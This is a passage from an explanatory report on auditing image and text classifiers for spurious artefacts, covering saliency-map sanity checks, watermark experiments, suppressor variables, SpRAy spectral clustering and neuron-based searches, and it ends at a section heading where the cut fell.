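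Later work has kept the test but revised the scoring. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes either averaging over noisy samples to reduce noise or replacing the similarity score with a measure of how much more complex the maps become after full randomisation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the block-by-block procedure but omits the structural similarity index, a common measure of image similarity, because of Binder's results. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

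### A watermark that sometimes mattered

A method passes the randomisation test if its maps distinguish a trained network from a random one. An audit needs a finer distinction, between a trained network that relies on an artefact and an equally well-trained network that does not. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether maps can show this difference in *Feature salience* (2026).

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 pixels square, and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a pale, translucent logo with some text appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points for each division. This report calls the networks trained on the three versions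 the shortcut model, the balanced model and the clean model, respectively.

They then tested every model on all three kinds of data. The figures are AUROC values, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen dog picture as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat picture. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

| Model | Tested with mark mostly on dogs | Tested with mark on half of each | Tested without mark |
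|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced model | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean model | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The shortcut model did best where the mark was a useful clue and lost 13 points where it was not. The balanced model's results hardly changed. So the two models rely on the mark to different degrees, and a map useful for auditing should show that difference.

To measure what the maps showed, Clark and colleagues computed the relative importance of the marked region. This is the average absolute pixel score in the region divided by the average absolute pixel score in the whole picture. A region with 5% of the pixels and 10% of the importance has a relative importance of 2, and a region no more important than the rest has a value of 1. Their mark covered about 12% of the picture, so a value of 2 means it received about 24% of the total importance.

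They computed maps with integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a close relative of integrated gradients) and deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation). For comparison, they also treated the picture itself and the output of an edge filter as maps, although neither depends on a model. The filter subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours. The table gives the mean relative importance on marked test images, averaged over cats and dogs.

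| Map | Shortcut model | Balanced model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = −1) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Picture itself (no model) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On the same images without the mark, the region scored between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and model. The mark therefore stood out whenever it was present, even in the maps of a model trained without it. An auditor looking at a single map from the balanced model would see the watermark highlighted and might well conclude that the model relied on it.

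Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explained. The presence of the mark in the test image explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP with the epsilon rule). Whether the mark had been informative or balanced in training explained 2% or 3%. Placing the mark at random positions gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend far more on salience (brightness and sharp contrast in the test image) than on anything the model has learned.

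Inverting the colours reversed the result for some methods. Clark and colleagues re-encoded the pictures so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained the models again. This preserved the information in the pictures and the absolute output of the edge filter, and the new shortcut model relied on the mark as much as the old one had. But with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, the region now received less relative importance with the mark than without it, for all three models. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the shortcut and balanced models. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel value or by its distance from a zero baseline, and the pale mark now had values near zero. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the region more relative importance with the mark. An auditor using Gradient SHAP with this encoding could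 have missed a shortcut that lowered the model's AUROC by 14 points.

In a second study, Clark and colleagues tested lightness, a feature that has no location. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and separated each into hue, lightness and saturation. For the shortcut version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. For the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter, and for the baseline version they gave every picture the same spread of lightness. The shortcut model relied heavily on lightness, as its AUROC fell from 0.97 on data like its own to 0.64 on balanced data. Darkness was as strong a clue to "animal" as brightness was to "vehicle", so maps that tracked reliance should have given lightness more importance in both kinds of altered picture. Instead, four of the five methods gave lightness more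 importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whichever model they explained. Only deconvolution behaved as hoped, giving lightness more importance in both dark and bright pictures for the shortcut model and showing no such difference for the other two.

### Features that help without being informative

Salience is one possible reason for the balanced model's bright watermarks. Another is that the watermark is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the label but that a good model may still need to use.

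Suppose a picture has two pixels. Pixel $x_1$ lies on the animal and has a brightness of 2 for dogs and 0 for cats. Pixel $x_2$ lies on the background and is normally 0. A watermark, which is equally common on cats and dogs, adds 3 to both. On its own, $x_2$ says nothing about the label, because it is 3 for half the dogs and half the cats. But $x_1$ alone is now ambiguous, as it can be 2 or 5 for a dog and 0 or 3 for a cat. No single cut-off sorts these correctly, and the best one gets three of the four cases right. The difference

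$$f=x_1-x_2$$

is 2 for every dog and 0 for every cat. The best model subtracts the watermark, and to do that it has to measure the watermark somewhere.

For a marked dog, gradient times input gives (5, −3), so $x_2$ receives three eighths of the absolute importance. These values describe the calculation correctly, but it would be wrong to infer from them that the model uses the watermark as a clue. Someone who made this mistake might stop the model from using $x_2$, which would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 75%.

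Deleting pixels can also mislead an auditor about whether the model relies on the watermark. Setting $x_2$ to 0 in a marked cat raises the output from 0 to 3, above the value for any dog, yet adding or removing the whole watermark, which changes both pixels at once, leaves the output unchanged. An edit therefore has to alter the artefact as it occurs in real data, with all its effects on the picture.

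Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, examined this problem with artificial data in which they knew the role of every feature. Much of the disagreement since then is about what "important" should mean. Wilming's group holds that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label. By that definition, a map that highlights $x_2$ is wrong, but it is right under the definition behind most attribution methods, which treats the map as a description of how the model arrived at its output. An auditor looking for artefacts needs to know which features are associated with the label, but the available tools describe the model's calculations. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, conclude that current methods are unfit for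 quality control of models until researchers formally define what a correct explanation is for a given purpose.

Suppression could explain why the balanced model's maps highlighted the watermark, but it does not explain why the clean model's maps highlighted it even more strongly. Clark and colleagues therefore regard suppression as at most a minor influence in their experiment.

### How much weight the watermark result can bear

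For every method, the shortcut model's maps gave the mark more importance than the balanced model's maps did, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The figure of 2% to 3% understates this difference, because Clark and colleagues calculated that share over marked and unmarked images together, and every model scores close to 1 on unmarked images. For marked images alone, their published means and standard errors imply a share of roughly 10% to 20%, depending on the method. That is still too little for judging one picture. By averaging over many pictures, an auditor can easily detect the difference between 2.0 and 1.7 for the alpha-beta rule, but only if they have the balanced model's 1.7 for comparison.

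The shortcut model also relied only partly on the mark. A classifier that used only the mark would reach an AUROC of 0.80 on the shortcut data. The shortcut model reached 0.92 there and 0.79 on balanced data, so it must have learned a good deal about cats and dogs as well. The experiment does not show how the maps would compare for a model that depends almost entirely on its artefact, like the networks that Delzer and Bender trained with a 98% correlation.

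Absolute values are a more serious limitation. Clark and colleagues used them to measure general importance regardless of class, which discarded the signs, the information that best separates a clue from a nuisance. Suppose that in the map for "dog", each of 100 watermark pixels scores +0.5 for one model, while for another model half score +0.5 and half −0.5. The absolute total is 50 for both models, but the signed totals are 50 and 0, and only the first model treats the watermark as evidence for a dog. Sundararajan and Taly had shown in 2018 that keeping or dropping the signs can change whether a map appears to depend on the network. Clark and colleagues did not report signed maps, so nobody knows whether they would have told the models apart here. Their result does apply to the many auditors who look at unsigned heatmaps.

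The clean model's maps may have been partly right to highlight the mark. The mark was new to that model and lowered its AUROC from 0.90 without marks to 0.87 with marks on half of each class, and to 0.85 with marks mostly on dogs. This suggests that the mark pushed the model's scores towards "cat". If so, a map that highlighted the mark was accurate about what influenced the output but misleading about what the model had learned.

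The study also used one type of network, trained from scratch, with the default settings of each attribution method. Clark and colleagues defend the defaults by saying that they often follow the developers' recommendations and keep the experiment consistent with the study that found the source tag on horse photographs. They think that study should be reconsidered, because a tag is salient as well as informative. But the horse finding also rested on edits to the pictures. *Feature salience* undermines only the step before the edits, when a bright patch on the map is taken as evidence of reliance. The developers of LRP do not appear to have published a reply.

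*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, 2024), an earlier benchmark, also reports that popular methods often did not significantly outperform random maps and edge detectors at locating the features that determined the label in artificial images.

### Checks an auditor can run

These results suggest making three comparisons before interpreting a map. The comparisons depend on the supplier acting in good faith, because a supplier can manipulate the maps its model produces.

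Comparing the candidate with a randomised copy takes the least computation, because it requires no training. The auditor copies the candidate, replaces all its weights with random numbers, and computes maps of the same pictures for the same class, keeping the signs. The auditor needs more than one random copy to judge how similar two maps should be, since this isn't known in advance. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to weather-forecasting models, has a good design: it uses five random copies and compares the trained model's maps with the random ones, the random ones with each other, and both kinds with the input. The trained model's maps resembled the random maps less than the random maps resembled each other, so training had changed the maps more than a different set of random numbers would. If a candidate's maps fail this comparison, the auditor should switch to another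 attribution method. Passing shows only that the weights make some difference to the maps.

An edge filter costs even less and catches a different error. The auditor computes the relative importance of the suspicious region from the filter's output and compares it with the figure from the maps. In the cat and dog experiment, the filter gave 1.7, and so did four of the five methods for the balanced model. A value of 1.7 in a candidate's maps would therefore have been no evidence of anything. Comparing maps only with random ones sets a lower bar. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that the network's confidence fell about 2.6 times faster when pixels disappeared in the order given by Grad-CAM than when they disappeared at random. It takes this as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. In a close-up of a hand,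 however, an edge filter or a simple blob in the middle of the frame would probably beat a random order too. (The researchers also randomised the weights, and the maps lost their focus on the hand, which is better evidence.)

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) adopted the stricter standard for maps meant to justify rejecting a product-review photograph as AI-generated. A map counted only if removing its highlighted regions lowered the detector's score more than removing the regions chosen by the best of three blind controls: random noise, a central blob and an edge map. The lower end of the confidence interval for that advantage also had to be above zero. With one detector, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map did better than random. With another, twelve of seventeen maps did so on edited photographs and eight on fully generated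 ones, but no version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either. A method that works on one candidate model may therefore fail on the next, so the auditor has to repeat the check for each one.

The auditor can also train a control model on the same task without the suspected correlation, then compare its maps with the candidate's on the same images. This check takes the most work, but it most directly tests whether the candidate relies on that correlation. Because both models receive the same images, the salience of edges or bright areas cannot explain a difference between their maps. The control should have the candidate's architecture, because LRP scores depend on how a network is built. The auditor should also train several copies of the control from different starting points, because two networks can differ by chance.

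An auditor should leave the artefact in the control's training data and spread it evenly over the classes, for example by pasting it onto pictures that lack it. In the experiment with cats and dogs, removing the artefact altogether would have given the wrong answer. With the alpha-beta rule, the mark had a relative importance of 3.0 in the clean model's maps and 2.0 in the shortcut model's, so the clean model would have seemed to rely on the mark more. The balanced model's maps gave 1.7, which correctly ranked it below the shortcut model.

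To build such a control, the auditor must know what the artefact is, and an auditor who knows that can also measure reliance directly. The drop in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 was much clearer than any difference between the maps. Control models are more useful for testing whether an attribution method can be trusted on this kind of data, before it is used to look for artefacts that nobody has thought of. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with a shortcut planted at four different rates and checked whether the importance assigned to the real content of the pictures fell as the models relied more on the shortcut. For the paper's own method, which scores whole concepts instead of pixels, this importance correlated with accuracy measured without the shortcut, at 0.85 on celebrity portraits and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of the three versions of a rival method tracked reliance consistently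 on both datasets. An audit team could run the same test with its own attribution method and images, planting a mark about the size and contrast of the artefacts it fears.

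## Searching the maps of a whole dataset for unintended features

A team that trusts its attribution method still has to decide which maps to look at. Opening a few dozen at random is the natural start, and it works when an artefact is common. In the example of the classifier that reads only a tag, 98% of the class B images carry the tag, so almost any map for that class would show it. A rare artefact can easily escape. If 1% of the images carry it, the chance that 50 random maps all miss it is

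$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing the artefact even once, the auditor needs $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99\approx 298$ maps, so about 300.

Sampling class by class doesn't help much. Suppose a dataset has 20 classes of equal size and the artefact occurs in only one of them. The 1% then amounts to 20% of that class, and 14 maps from it give a 95% chance of including an affected image. But the auditor does not know which class to look in, and 14 maps from each of 20 classes make 280. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so finding an artefact that affects 1% of the images in one unknown class would take about 300,000 maps, or more than 800 hours at ten seconds each.

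Even then, an auditor could easily dismiss one bright corner among 300 maps as noise, and the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs showed that a single bright watermark proves little anyway. The same bright corner in thirty maps is much harder to overlook when the maps are side by side. Delzer and Bender add that sensible-looking maps for some images do not show that a model ignores the artefact, because those images may not contain it.

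### Spectral relevance analysis, step by step

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) automatically groups similar maps, so the auditor can inspect a handful of clusters instead of thousands of separate maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, the study with the tagged horse photographs.

The software first computes a map of the same output, such as the score for "horse", for every image of a class. It then shrinks all the maps to one small size. Shrinking a map from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28 reduces it from 50,176 scores to 784, which makes the later steps faster and the statistics more manageable. It also puts a tag in the same cell even if the tag sits a few pixels further left in one picture than in another. However, a very small mark may disappear.

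Next, the software measures how similar each pair of maps is. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The user chooses $\sigma$, which sets how fast it falls. Two maps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61 if $\sigma=1$ and 0.14 if $\sigma=0.5$. The software usually keeps the similarities between each map and its $k$ nearest neighbours and sets the rest to zero. This gives a graph in which each map is a point and each remaining similarity is the strength of a link.

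Clustering the maps works best for artefacts that appear in the same place across images, because the distance compares maps cell by cell. Two maps that highlight the same logo in opposite corners are far apart by this measure. For a feature whose position varies, the auditor can instead cluster the relevance scores of an inner layer's channels, averaged over all positions.

To find groups in the graph, the software forms a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Let $S$ be the matrix of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $S$. Then

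$$L=I-D^{-1}S$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. (Some versions use $D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2}$ in place of $D^{-1}S$, which gives the same eigenvalues.) The eigenvalues of $L$, sorted from the smallest up, indicate how many groups there are. If the graph falls into separate pieces with no links between them, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces. If a few weak links join the pieces, those eigenvalues are small instead of zero, and the next one is much larger. This jump is the eigengap.

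Four maps are enough to see it. Suppose the first two highlight a horse and the last two highlight a corner tag. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs, and we leave out the similarity of a map with itself. Every row of $S$ then adds up to 1, so

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9&-0.05&-0.05\\-0.9&1&-0.05&-0.05\\-0.05&-0.05&1&-0.9\\-0.05&-0.05&-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

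The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The large gap after the second suggests two groups. If all four maps were equally similar, with every similarity at one third, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the gap after the first would suggest a single group.

The eigenvectors show which map belongs to which group. In the example, the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.2 is (1, 1, −1, −1), with one sign for the horse maps and the other for the tag maps. In general, the software takes the eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$ of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix called the spectral embedding. Row $i$ gives the position of map $i$ in a $k$-dimensional space. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then divides these positions into clusters.

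A method such as t-SNE or UMAP plots the maps as points in two dimensions and tries to keep similar maps close together. The auditor looks at the pictures in each cluster alongside their maps and tries to identify what the maps have in common. This takes human judgement, because clustering can separate the tag maps from the horse maps but cannot determine which feature the team intended.

Clustering the pictures themselves would be simpler, but it would group those that look alike, such as pictures of meadows, whether or not the classifier uses the meadow.

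### What the clusters showed for horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the Fisher vector classifier's maps for the PASCAL horse photographs and found four strategies, each appearing as a cluster of maps. In one cluster, the maps highlighted a horse and rider. In two others, they highlighted the source tag, with upright photographs in one cluster and wide photographs in the other. In the fourth, they highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding-ground equipment. The tag probably produced two clusters because resizing the maps to the same shape distorts upright and wide photographs differently. An auditor should therefore not treat the number of clusters as the number of features.

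The researchers already knew about the tag, so the horse result mainly showed that the procedure works. They had not known about a problem it found with aeroplanes. The deep neural network in the same study accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of photographs that were not square. On aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 PASCAL classes by hand without noticing this. SpRAy pointed to the aeroplane class because the eigenvalues for that class had large gaps, and the plot showed clearly separate clusters. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

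The problem was easy to miss because a strip of empty sky next to an aeroplane looks harmless, and someone who expects the aeroplane to matter will look at the aeroplane. Unlike the horse tag, the padding came from the team's own preparation of the data. An audit should therefore compute maps on the exact input the network receives, including any padding, since maps cropped to the original photograph would have hidden the problem.

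Software is now available for some of this work. Anders and colleagues released two companions to Zennit, the package that computes LRP maps. CoRelAy computes the clusters from the maps and stores intermediate results, so a user who changes one setting doesn't have to rerun the earlier steps. ViRelAy is a web application that shows the pictures, maps, clusters, plot and eigenvalues together. A user can select a group of points on the plot and see the matching pictures overlaid with their maps.

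The software was also tried on the PASCAL horse maps, which were being examined again. The plot for birds was one even cloud, while the plot for horses had several small clusters off to one side. Each cluster contained pictures with a different copyright notice, and in one cluster, parts of the horses even counted slightly against the label "horse".

Clustering does not correct misleading maps, though. Maps that highlight a watermark whether or not the model relies on it, as in the experiment with cats and dogs, resemble each other, so SpRAy may well cluster them together. The comparisons with a randomised copy of the network and with an edge filter also work for clusters. If the same cluster appears in those comparisons, the auditor knows that the dataset contains a watermark but not whether the classifier uses it, which is worth testing.

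### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading 20 sets of eigenvalues by eye is easy, but 1,000 is too many. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes, so that the auditor can start with the most suspicious ones. For each class, the software divides the spectral embedding into clusters and compares two quantities, the spread within clusters and the spread between them:

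$$S^{(w)}=\sum_{k}\sum_{x_i\in c_k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top,\qquad S^{(b)}=\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of map $i$, $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $c_k$, and $\mu$ is the centre of all the maps. Fisher discriminant analysis, an old statistical method, finds the directions in which the second quantity is largest relative to the first and gives a separability score $R$. The right number of clusters is unknown, so the software tries a set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings and averages:

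$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}}R(C)$$

A high $\tau$ means that some of the maps for a class are very different from the others.

Anders and colleagues first tested this on artefacts they had planted themselves. They made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. In each version, they gave a distinctive colour to 20% of the examples of one digit, then trained a network on it. To see how much each network relied on the colour, they coloured every test image. Six of the ten networks had clearly separated maps, and the accuracy of five of these fell from 98% or 99% on normal digits to below 30% on coloured ones. The sixth, trained with coloured 1s, was largely unaffected, so its high score was close to a false alarm. The network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, but its $\tau$ was near zero, so an auditor relying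 on the ranking would have missed it. The test was also limited to colour, which is about as simple as an artefact can be.

They then moved to ImageNet and a widely used pretrained network, VGG-16. The clusters led them to a varied collection of suspects:

| Class | What the pictures in a suspicious cluster had in common |
|---|---|
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn laptop lid on a white background, with different designs printed on it |
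| Garbage truck | A watermark |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle and a second watermark at the bottom right |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Jigsaw puzzle | An outline of puzzle pieces laid over the picture |
| Stole | The head of a shop mannequin |
| Swimming trunks | A man's bare upper body |

Several entries, unlike watermarks and similar artefacts, are part of the photographed scene. Shops photograph stoles on mannequins, and men in swimming trunks usually have bare chests. Whether a classifier may use such a feature depends on the task. Relying on mannequins might work for a search engine for shopping pictures, but it would not work for a system that has to recognise a stole on a person.

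The swimming trunks also show why an auditor should look beyond the most conspicuous cluster. Anders and colleagues divided the class into 32 clusters, then removed them one at a time and recalculated the score to find which ones made the class stand out. The two clusters that contributed most held ordinary pictures of swimming trunks that resembled each other, and the bare chests came third. The separation was clearest in an inner layer of the network, whereas the laptop lid and the grey border separated best in the input pixels. A lid that always appears in the same place is easy to match pixel by pixel, but a chest varies in position, size and pose, and only the inner layers represent it similarly from one picture to the next. A search limited to pixel maps would therefore favour features with a fixed position, such as watermarks and borders.

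To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues inspected 103 classes by eye and noted which contained a likely artefact. Among the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$, those with an artefact tended to rank above those without. However, the ranking did no better than chance on 63 classes drawn at random. The researchers attribute this to the small number of artefacts in those classes, which does make the estimate rough. But the random classes are the fairest test because they cover the whole range of scores. On this evidence, the top of the list is a good place to start, but the order further down means little. The researchers warn that even a class near the very bottom may contain an artefact. They also decided what counted as an artefact, so another team might have counted differently.

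They compared artefacts with backdoors, which an attacker plants on purpose, in two experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For the backdoor, they put a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels on 10% of all the pictures and changed their labels to "airplane". A method that looks for outliers in the network's hidden values picked out the altered pictures perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. For the artefact, they put the same patch on a quarter of the real airplanes, and the method did hardly better than guessing. A frog labelled "airplane" is an outlier among airplanes, but a real airplane with a patch still has all the other features of an airplane, so its hidden values look normal. A team that scans its training data for backdoors therefore can't assume that it has also checked for artefacts.

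The same study includes a medical case, the ISIC 2019 collection of skin photographs. Some of the photographs show a colourful plaster, and in this dataset the plasters appear only beside melanocytic nevi, which are harmless moles. This problem was already known, so the case is no evidence that SpRAy would have found it, but it does show how plasters may affect a network's predictions. Anders and colleagues trained a network that reached 82% test accuracy, then found the direction in one of its deeper layers that separated moles with plasters from moles without. When they shifted the hidden values of every picture in that direction, the average probability of "harmless mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. Maps for the direction itself highlighted mainly the plasters. A patient with a plaster next to a melanoma could therefore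 be wrongly told it is harmless, although shifting hidden values is a cruder intervention than adding a plaster to a photograph.

### Where SpRAy lost its way

The 2019 and 2020 studies, by the group that developed SpRAy, mostly report what the method found. Measuring what it misses requires data in which the images with the artefact are already known. Delzer and Bender, whose networks learned from a strong spurious correlation, ran such a test in April 2026. They used SpRAy to label every training and validation image as having or lacking the misleading feature, then compared its labels with the correct ones.

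Four of the tasks had 1,000 images each, 500 per class. In the simplest, the network had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the brightness of the background was the misleading feature. The others were the smiling faces with a watermark, the tissue images from two hospitals, and the blond hair that correlated with the person's sex. Each task came in two variants. In the symmetric variant, each class had a minority group of 10 images. In the asymmetric variant, one class had 250 images with the feature and 250 without, and the other had a minority group of 10.

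Delzer and Bender report what share of the images in each SpRAy group belonged there. Readers can calculate how many of the 10 minority images SpRAy found from these shares and the group sizes.

| Task and variant | Class | Images SpRAy put in the minority group | Correct | Minority images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark | 10 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright | 11 | 82% | 9 of 10 |
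| Squares, asymmetric | Bright | 9 | 100% | 9 of 10 |
| Watermark, symmetric | Not smiling | 30 | 20% | 6 of 10 |
| Watermark, symmetric | Smiling | 12 | 58% | 7 of 10 |
| Watermark, asymmetric | Both | No usable labels | | |
| Tissue, symmetric | Healthy | No usable labels | | |
| Tissue, symmetric | Tumour | 11 | 73% | 8 of 10 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | Tumour | 11 | 82% | 9 of 10 |
| Hair colour, both variants | Both | No usable labels | | |

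SpRAy labelled the squares almost perfectly but failed completely on sex. The 20% for one watermark group means that SpRAy put 30 images in the group and 6 of them belonged there, out of 10 that existed. An auditor who opened that cluster would see six bold watermarks among 30 faces, and might well notice them. Retraining the network on these labels would be more of a problem, because 24 of the 30 would be wrong. Corrections that used SpRAy's labels generally gave worse results than those that used the true ones. On the asymmetric tissue images, SpRAy found most of the tumour minority but had difficulty with the evenly split healthy class, where only 65% to 71% of the labels were right. In a fifth dataset, real images of ovarian follicles in which size is misleadingly correlated with maturity, between 63% and 97% of the labels were right, depending on the group.

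One cause is the complexity of the feature. Background brightness is a single property that covers most of the picture. But a network may recognise a person's sex from the beard, hairstyle, eyebrows, chin and make-up, in a different mixture for each face, so the maps of men do not share a clear pattern. The watermark seems simple, and Delzer and Bender expected better results with it, given the earlier success with the horse tags. But every face in their data had a watermark whose opacity varied continuously, so there was no sharp difference between having the artefact and lacking it. The mark also covered little of the picture and sometimes blended into the background.

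Another cause is the small number of images, only ten. SpRAy needs the maps within a group to resemble each other and differ from the rest. Ten faces may vary so much in other respects that they never form a cluster, especially next to a group of 490. Ten images were enough for the squares because little else varied.

When there are few images, other features can also correlate with the label by accident. A few tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them. In the symmetric variant, all of these happened to be healthy, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour difference between hospitals. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both as failures because they wanted labels for a particular feature. For an audit, though, these may be the most encouraging results in the study, because an auditor wants to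 find features like a black bar that occurs only with healthy tissue, and nobody had planted this one. The study could not measure how much the networks relied on the bars or backgrounds because it had no labels for them.

The settings made a large difference. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, perhaps because the groups were so unequal in size. Of four algorithms, only DBSCAN sometimes worked, so the researchers drew most of the cluster boundaries by hand in ViRelAy after comparing many plots. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but also tended to break the large group into pieces, which could look like extra strategies. The choice of layer mattered most. An early layer worked better for the task involving the brightness of the squares' background, and layers close to the output usually worked better for the other tasks. The clarity of the maps did not reliably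 predict the quality of the clusters, since clear maps of faces often gave poor clusters and untidy maps of squares gave good ones.

All this tuning was done with the right answer known. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not know what the artefact was, or whether there was one, could have found the same clusters. The figures in the table are therefore closer to the best SpRAy could do on these data than to what an auditor should expect. In another respect, the test was harder than an audit. With a 98% correlation, the images that fit the spurious rule make up most of each class, and the small cluster consists of the exceptions. An auditor could discover the watermark without isolating those exceptions, because a few random maps of smiling faces would show it. SpRAy is most useful in the reverse situation, such as the horse photographs, where a minority of the images carry the artefact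 and the rest give the classifier no reason to use it.

An auditor might inspect a few random maps per class to find common artefacts and use SpRAy to find rare ones. Clustering at several layers, including the input, is worthwhile, as is inspecting every small cluster, even if it ranks low. Finding no suspicious clusters is weak evidence that a model is sound.

### Searching by neuron

SpRAy sorts images, so the auditor's work grows with the number of clusters in each class. Another approach sorts the features the network has learned. In most image classifiers, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, so neuron $j$, with activation $a_j$ and weight $w_{cj}$ for class $c$, adds exactly $w_{cj}a_j$ to the score. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, averaged this product over the images a network assigned to a class and selected the neurons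 with the highest averages. For each neuron, they showed people a few images that activated it strongly, with a map of where it responded. These people judged whether the neuron responded to part of the object or to something that accompanied it, such as fingers in pictures of sticking plasters.

Reviewing five neurons per class, with five images for each neuron, means looking at 25,000 images for all of ImageNet, whereas random checks would require 300,000 maps. Once someone has judged a neuron, reviewers can also use its activations to find the same feature in images that nobody has looked at.

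But a single neuron may respond to several things at once, so Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, combined the neurons' contributions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the contributions for a class vary most. They then inspected the images at the extremes of these directions. They also set a stricter standard, calling a feature harmful only if it triggered the class by itself, in pictures without the object. For example, networks classified pictures of bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds. Because these are real photographs, they confirm the suspicion without the concern that an edited picture may look unnatural.

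Averages can hide rare artefacts. Suppose one neuron adds 10 points to the class score, but only in the 1% of images with a watermark, while another adds 1 point in every image. Their averages are 0.1 and 1, so the watermark neuron would probably not make a shortlist of five, even though it may determine the predicted class whenever it is active. Also ranking the neurons by their largest contributions would catch it. The principal components can miss rare artefacts too, because a feature that occurs in few images accounts for little of the variation.

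### Tracing a word back to the training data

Text classifiers also learn artefacts, but their maps are hard to stack and compare because the third word of one sentence doesn't correspond to the third word of another. A map may also highlight a word without making clear why it matters. Suppose a film review classifier gives a high score to the word "seven". The word may come from a rating at the end of the review, a film title, or a count of something, and the auditor can only find out which of these the classifier learned from by checking the training data.

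*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced training-feature attribution. This method uses instance attribution, which estimates which training examples most influenced a given prediction, to retrieve those examples, and then scores the words in them. In the film example, the auditor might get ten training reviews in which the highlighted words were all part of a rating such as "seven out of ten". These reviews would show the pattern in the training data that made the one suspicious word in the test review's map useful to the classifier.

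The method found artefacts efficiently when the researchers had a challenging validation set, with examples on which the usual shortcuts fail. A small user study was also promising. Such a validation set is hard to build before deployment, because a team usually needs some idea of what the shortcut is before it can collect examples that break it. Errors on data from a new source, such as reviews from another website, might serve as a starting point.

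## Testing a suspected artefact by changing the input

Searching the maps gives the auditor a list of suspected artefacts, such as a watermark, a black bar or a strip of padding. As with the tag on the horse photographs, the classifier's reliance on any of them is only a hypothesis until the auditor tests it. The auditor changes the artefact, leaves the rest of the image alone and compares the classifier's outputs for the original and edited images. If the outputs differ, the change to the artefact caused the difference, provided that the edit changed nothing else.

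### Removing, adding and swapping the artefact

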